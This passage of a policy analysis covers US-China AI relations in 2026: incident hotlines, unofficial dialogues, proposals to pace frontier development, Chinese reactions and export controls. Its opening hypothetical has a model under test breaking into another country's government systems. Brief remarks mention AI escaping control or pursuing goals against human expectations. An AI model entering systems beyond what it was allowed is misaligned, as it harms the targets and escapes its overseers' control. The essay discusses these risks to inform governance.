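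If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, an American official might not have thought the event serious enough to report, because nobody was hurt. The ministry's security staff would have seen an intrusion from an American company's systems, and they would have been unlikely to guess that a model had caused it by accident during a test. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that without shared criteria for when to warn and how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

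A prompt call would help a great deal in this case. But the American government can pass on only what it knows, and companies don't have to report every such event. The government would also have to admit to a rival that a leading American company had lost track of a model. A low threshold for calls would make them routine and therefore less embarrassing, but it would also overwhelm officials with minor reports and reveal more about what each country's models can do. The two governments could start by agreeing on a few examples of events that always require a call, such as a model entering the other country's government systems without permission.

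### What unofficial talks can do

The researchers, former officials and company staff who attend Track 2 dialogues can suggest ideas more freely than diplomats because they can't commit their governments to anything. If a diplomat suggests a definition of an AI incident, colleagues at home will treat it as a stated position and ask who approved it. A professor can suggest the same definition without that problem, and if the other side likes it, both groups can explain it to officials at home. Sheehan would use these talks for less sensitive subjects and leave the rest to the governments.

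*Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (QOSHE, 2026) describes an American columnist's meetings with party advisers and AI lab directors in Beijing. The columnist recalls telling one person there that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up nuclear coordination. The person replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". Americans who promote the incident channel as a new red telephone intend the comparison to be reassuring, but at least one listener in Beijing was not reassured by it.

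It is much harder to show that Track 2 talks have changed policy. Carnegie, Fu Ying's center at Tsinghua and Xue Lan's institute held a workshop on AI crises in July 2025, and fourteen months later the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents. The workshop may have helped, but hotlines are an obvious idea with a famous precedent, and Bessent pushed for this one. Singer organizes such dialogues, so he is well placed to know what they achieve but may be biased in their favor. The talks' most visible product so far is information, including some of what Carnegie's researchers have reported about Chinese views on slowing AI development.

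### What pacing would take

Pacing means slowing the development of frontier AI so that safety work and oversight can keep up. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies said publicly that pacing might become necessary.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, warned of the dangers of unchecked AI development and set out a plan to slow work on new models and place independent evaluators inside the companies. He wrote that American companies could slow down only as far as their lead over authoritarian states allowed. He asked Washington to protect that lead by tightening controls on chips and stopping Chinese developers from training models on the output of American ones.

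Three days later, Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, answered questions about the idea. Leicht named three conditions:

1. **A shared standard.** Companies must agree on what "paced" development means. The standard could limit what models are able to do, how developers use their computing power, or how they divide resources between running current models and building new ones.
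2. **A way to check.** Independent evaluators with access to a company's models, logs and internal messages could do it. So could government agencies, or the companies could investigate each other.
3. **Government backing.** The government would have to remove legal obstacles to cooperation, turn the industry's agreement into law so that nobody defects, and eventually take it abroad.

A limit on the share of computing power used to develop new models would be hard to enforce, because a developer's current model writes much of the code for the next one. If companies agreed to use no more than half of their computing power for development, a company that wanted to go faster could count the hours its model works on that code as running an old model rather than building a new one. A limit on abilities avoids this problem but depends on tests that can reliably detect those abilities. If-then commitments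 have the same weakness.

Singer adds that the science of checking compliance is young and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible. Checking compliance between countries is also politically difficult. Anthropic might let an American evaluator read its internal messages, but it is hard to imagine OpenAI opening its logs to a Chinese evaluator, or DeepSeek to an American one. Sheehan's parallel approach requires no trust or inspections because neither country has to give anything up. Pacing would require both to give something up, so the AI dialogue could succeed on Sheehan's terms without bringing a joint slowdown any closer.

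Government backing was the condition furthest from being met. On September 14, Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Leicht thought Congress was unlikely to act in time, and warned that if even one major developer refused to slow down, the risk would be almost as great.

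### Does China reject a slowdown?

On the same day as Trump's post, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American debate "fear-mongering". The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War script". Many readers concluded that China had rejected the idea, and some concluded that it had rejected any cooperation on safety.

Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, disagree. They find that China's technical and policy communities are skeptical of pacing, as many Americans are, but have not rejected it outright. Some doubt Amodei's motives, and others doubt that the plan would work. The article draws on three kinds of evidence, which deserve different weight.

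Sheehan and Zhuang observe that the official statements and state media editorials mostly attack what Amodei says about China and say little about pacing itself. They argue that if someone presents a policy together with an attack on the Communist Party, the party will answer the attack. Events over the summer give this some support. The Chinese government responded to Amodei within two days, but had not responded to earlier calls for slowing down from Altman and the employees, which Chinese media had covered. However, Amodei's essay also drew much more attention in the United States, so the anti-China passages may not fully explain the response.

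The state press did not deny the danger. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes an expert who says that no winner can escape AI's risks and that cooperation is the only way forward. Two weeks after complaining of fear-mongering, Guo said China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. But the foreign ministry and papers like the Global Times exist to manage China's public image, so their statements are poor evidence of what the CAC or the NDRC would accept in private.

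Sheehan and Zhuang describe much of the coverage in China's technology and business press as fairly factual, reporting what American executives said and explaining the different camps. This counts against the idea that the whole country was outraged. It is weaker evidence of openness to pacing, because a reporter can describe a proposal without liking it. Chinese editors also work under censorship, and a warm endorsement would have been risky once the foreign ministry had spoken, so the coverage may hide some support, but nobody can tell how much.

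The conclusion depends most on the private conversations, in which "some influential members" of China's AI policy community expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in pacing as one response. These remarks are stronger evidence than public praise would be, because people gain little by departing from an official line in private. But "some" could mean a handful, and readers can't question them. Chinese experts who talk to American think tanks are probably more worried about AI, and more interested in cooperation, than their colleagues. They may also be saying what they think their guests want to hear.

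Even a correct account of expert opinion might not predict policy. Lawfare published an argument that AI in China is primarily a state-led project, tied to economic modernization and national security. Outside experts have shaped many details of Chinese AI rules, but the leadership set the priorities. Whether to slow the country's most important technology is a question of priorities, so the leadership would likely decide it.

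A more authoritative sign appeared in mid-November, when *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down. Meanwhile, Chinese companies were talking openly about AI that improves itself, which might cause the danger *Qiushi* described. Zhipu, one of the country's leading developers, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". The United States is in roughly the same situation, with leading developers pursuing self-improving AI despite warnings about the danger.

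Sheehan and Zhuang's distinction between skepticism and rejection is useful only if it predicts different behavior. Skeptics who doubt that pacing can work should become more interested if someone shows a reliable way to check compliance, and those who doubt Amodei's motives should respond better to a version of the proposal without the chip controls. If Beijing turned down such a proposal too, the distinction would lose most of its practical value. Singer, however, expects China's position to change mainly when its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

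### Slowing only one side

The most common argument against pacing is about China. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears that America must slow down before it builds something that escapes human control, but that it can't unless China does, and China won't. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China.

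Sheehan and Zhuang's findings weaken the claim that China won't slow down, but they fall far short of showing that it will. The claim that America can't slow down alone is also too strong. By Amodei's reasoning, a country that is six months ahead could wait two months and still lead. If Chinese developers learn as much from American models as he says, an American delay would also slow them a little. But this would allow a delay of months at most, and it assumes that the lead is easy to measure and that Chinese companies don't use the time to make a breakthrough.

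Sheehan's parallel approach avoids the objection, because testing its models better doesn't necessarily make a company fall behind. He admits the approach might not be enough. If the main danger is that models are improving faster than anyone can learn to control them, better tests will make the problem clearer but won't solve it.

Others object to holding talks at all, because the talks themselves benefit Beijing. According to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), Chinese leaders want to extend the trade truce, buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls. A dialogue on AI risk helps with this and requires little of Beijing, since every new restriction then looks like a threat to the dialogue. Guo described the AI talks as part of building a stable relationship based on respect and equality, a diplomatic aim that has little to do with pathogens or runaway models.

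Sheehan and Singer both say Washington should refuse to trade chips for safety. Sheehan argues that safety work needs sustained effort, and that a government doing it only as a concession would do it badly. If Chinese officials want to discuss only chips, he would walk away. In November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. The summit went ahead anyway, and the talks had evidently not prevented the new controls. This is only one small test of their position, though, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the curbs to strain the truce.

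### Can export controls and cooperation coexist?

Some supporters of export controls fear that technical talks would give away what the controls protect. Sheehan accepts that this is a real risk in some areas, and his rule is to share techniques that help safety much more than capability. For example, he would want even an adversary to use a method that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. The rule is sensible, but nobody can measure safety and capability that precisely, so officials will have to rely on the judgment of experts, many of whom work for AI companies. Where sharing techniques seems too risky, Sheehan would keep the conversation to general approaches, which is safer but teaches participants less.

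Other critics say the export controls ruin cooperation. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports Chinese experts' view that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who don't share the aim of containing China. This is partly propaganda, but Amodei's essay made the argument easy to make because it asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, as Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The Global Times and China Daily read the essay as a plan to hold Chinese companies back first and build a global safety regime afterward, from a position of strength. On that reading, China would have to lose the AI race before it could negotiate the rules.

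Amodei's argument makes sense, since a company can wait for others only if it has a lead. Singer, like MacCarthy and Schonander, would keep the chip controls in place and off the agenda. That is probably the only arrangement Washington would accept, and Beijing has gone along with it so far. It works for exchanges about testing, which require China to give up little. China would have to give up much more in a joint slowdown, so its negotiators would have good reason to ask for chips in return.
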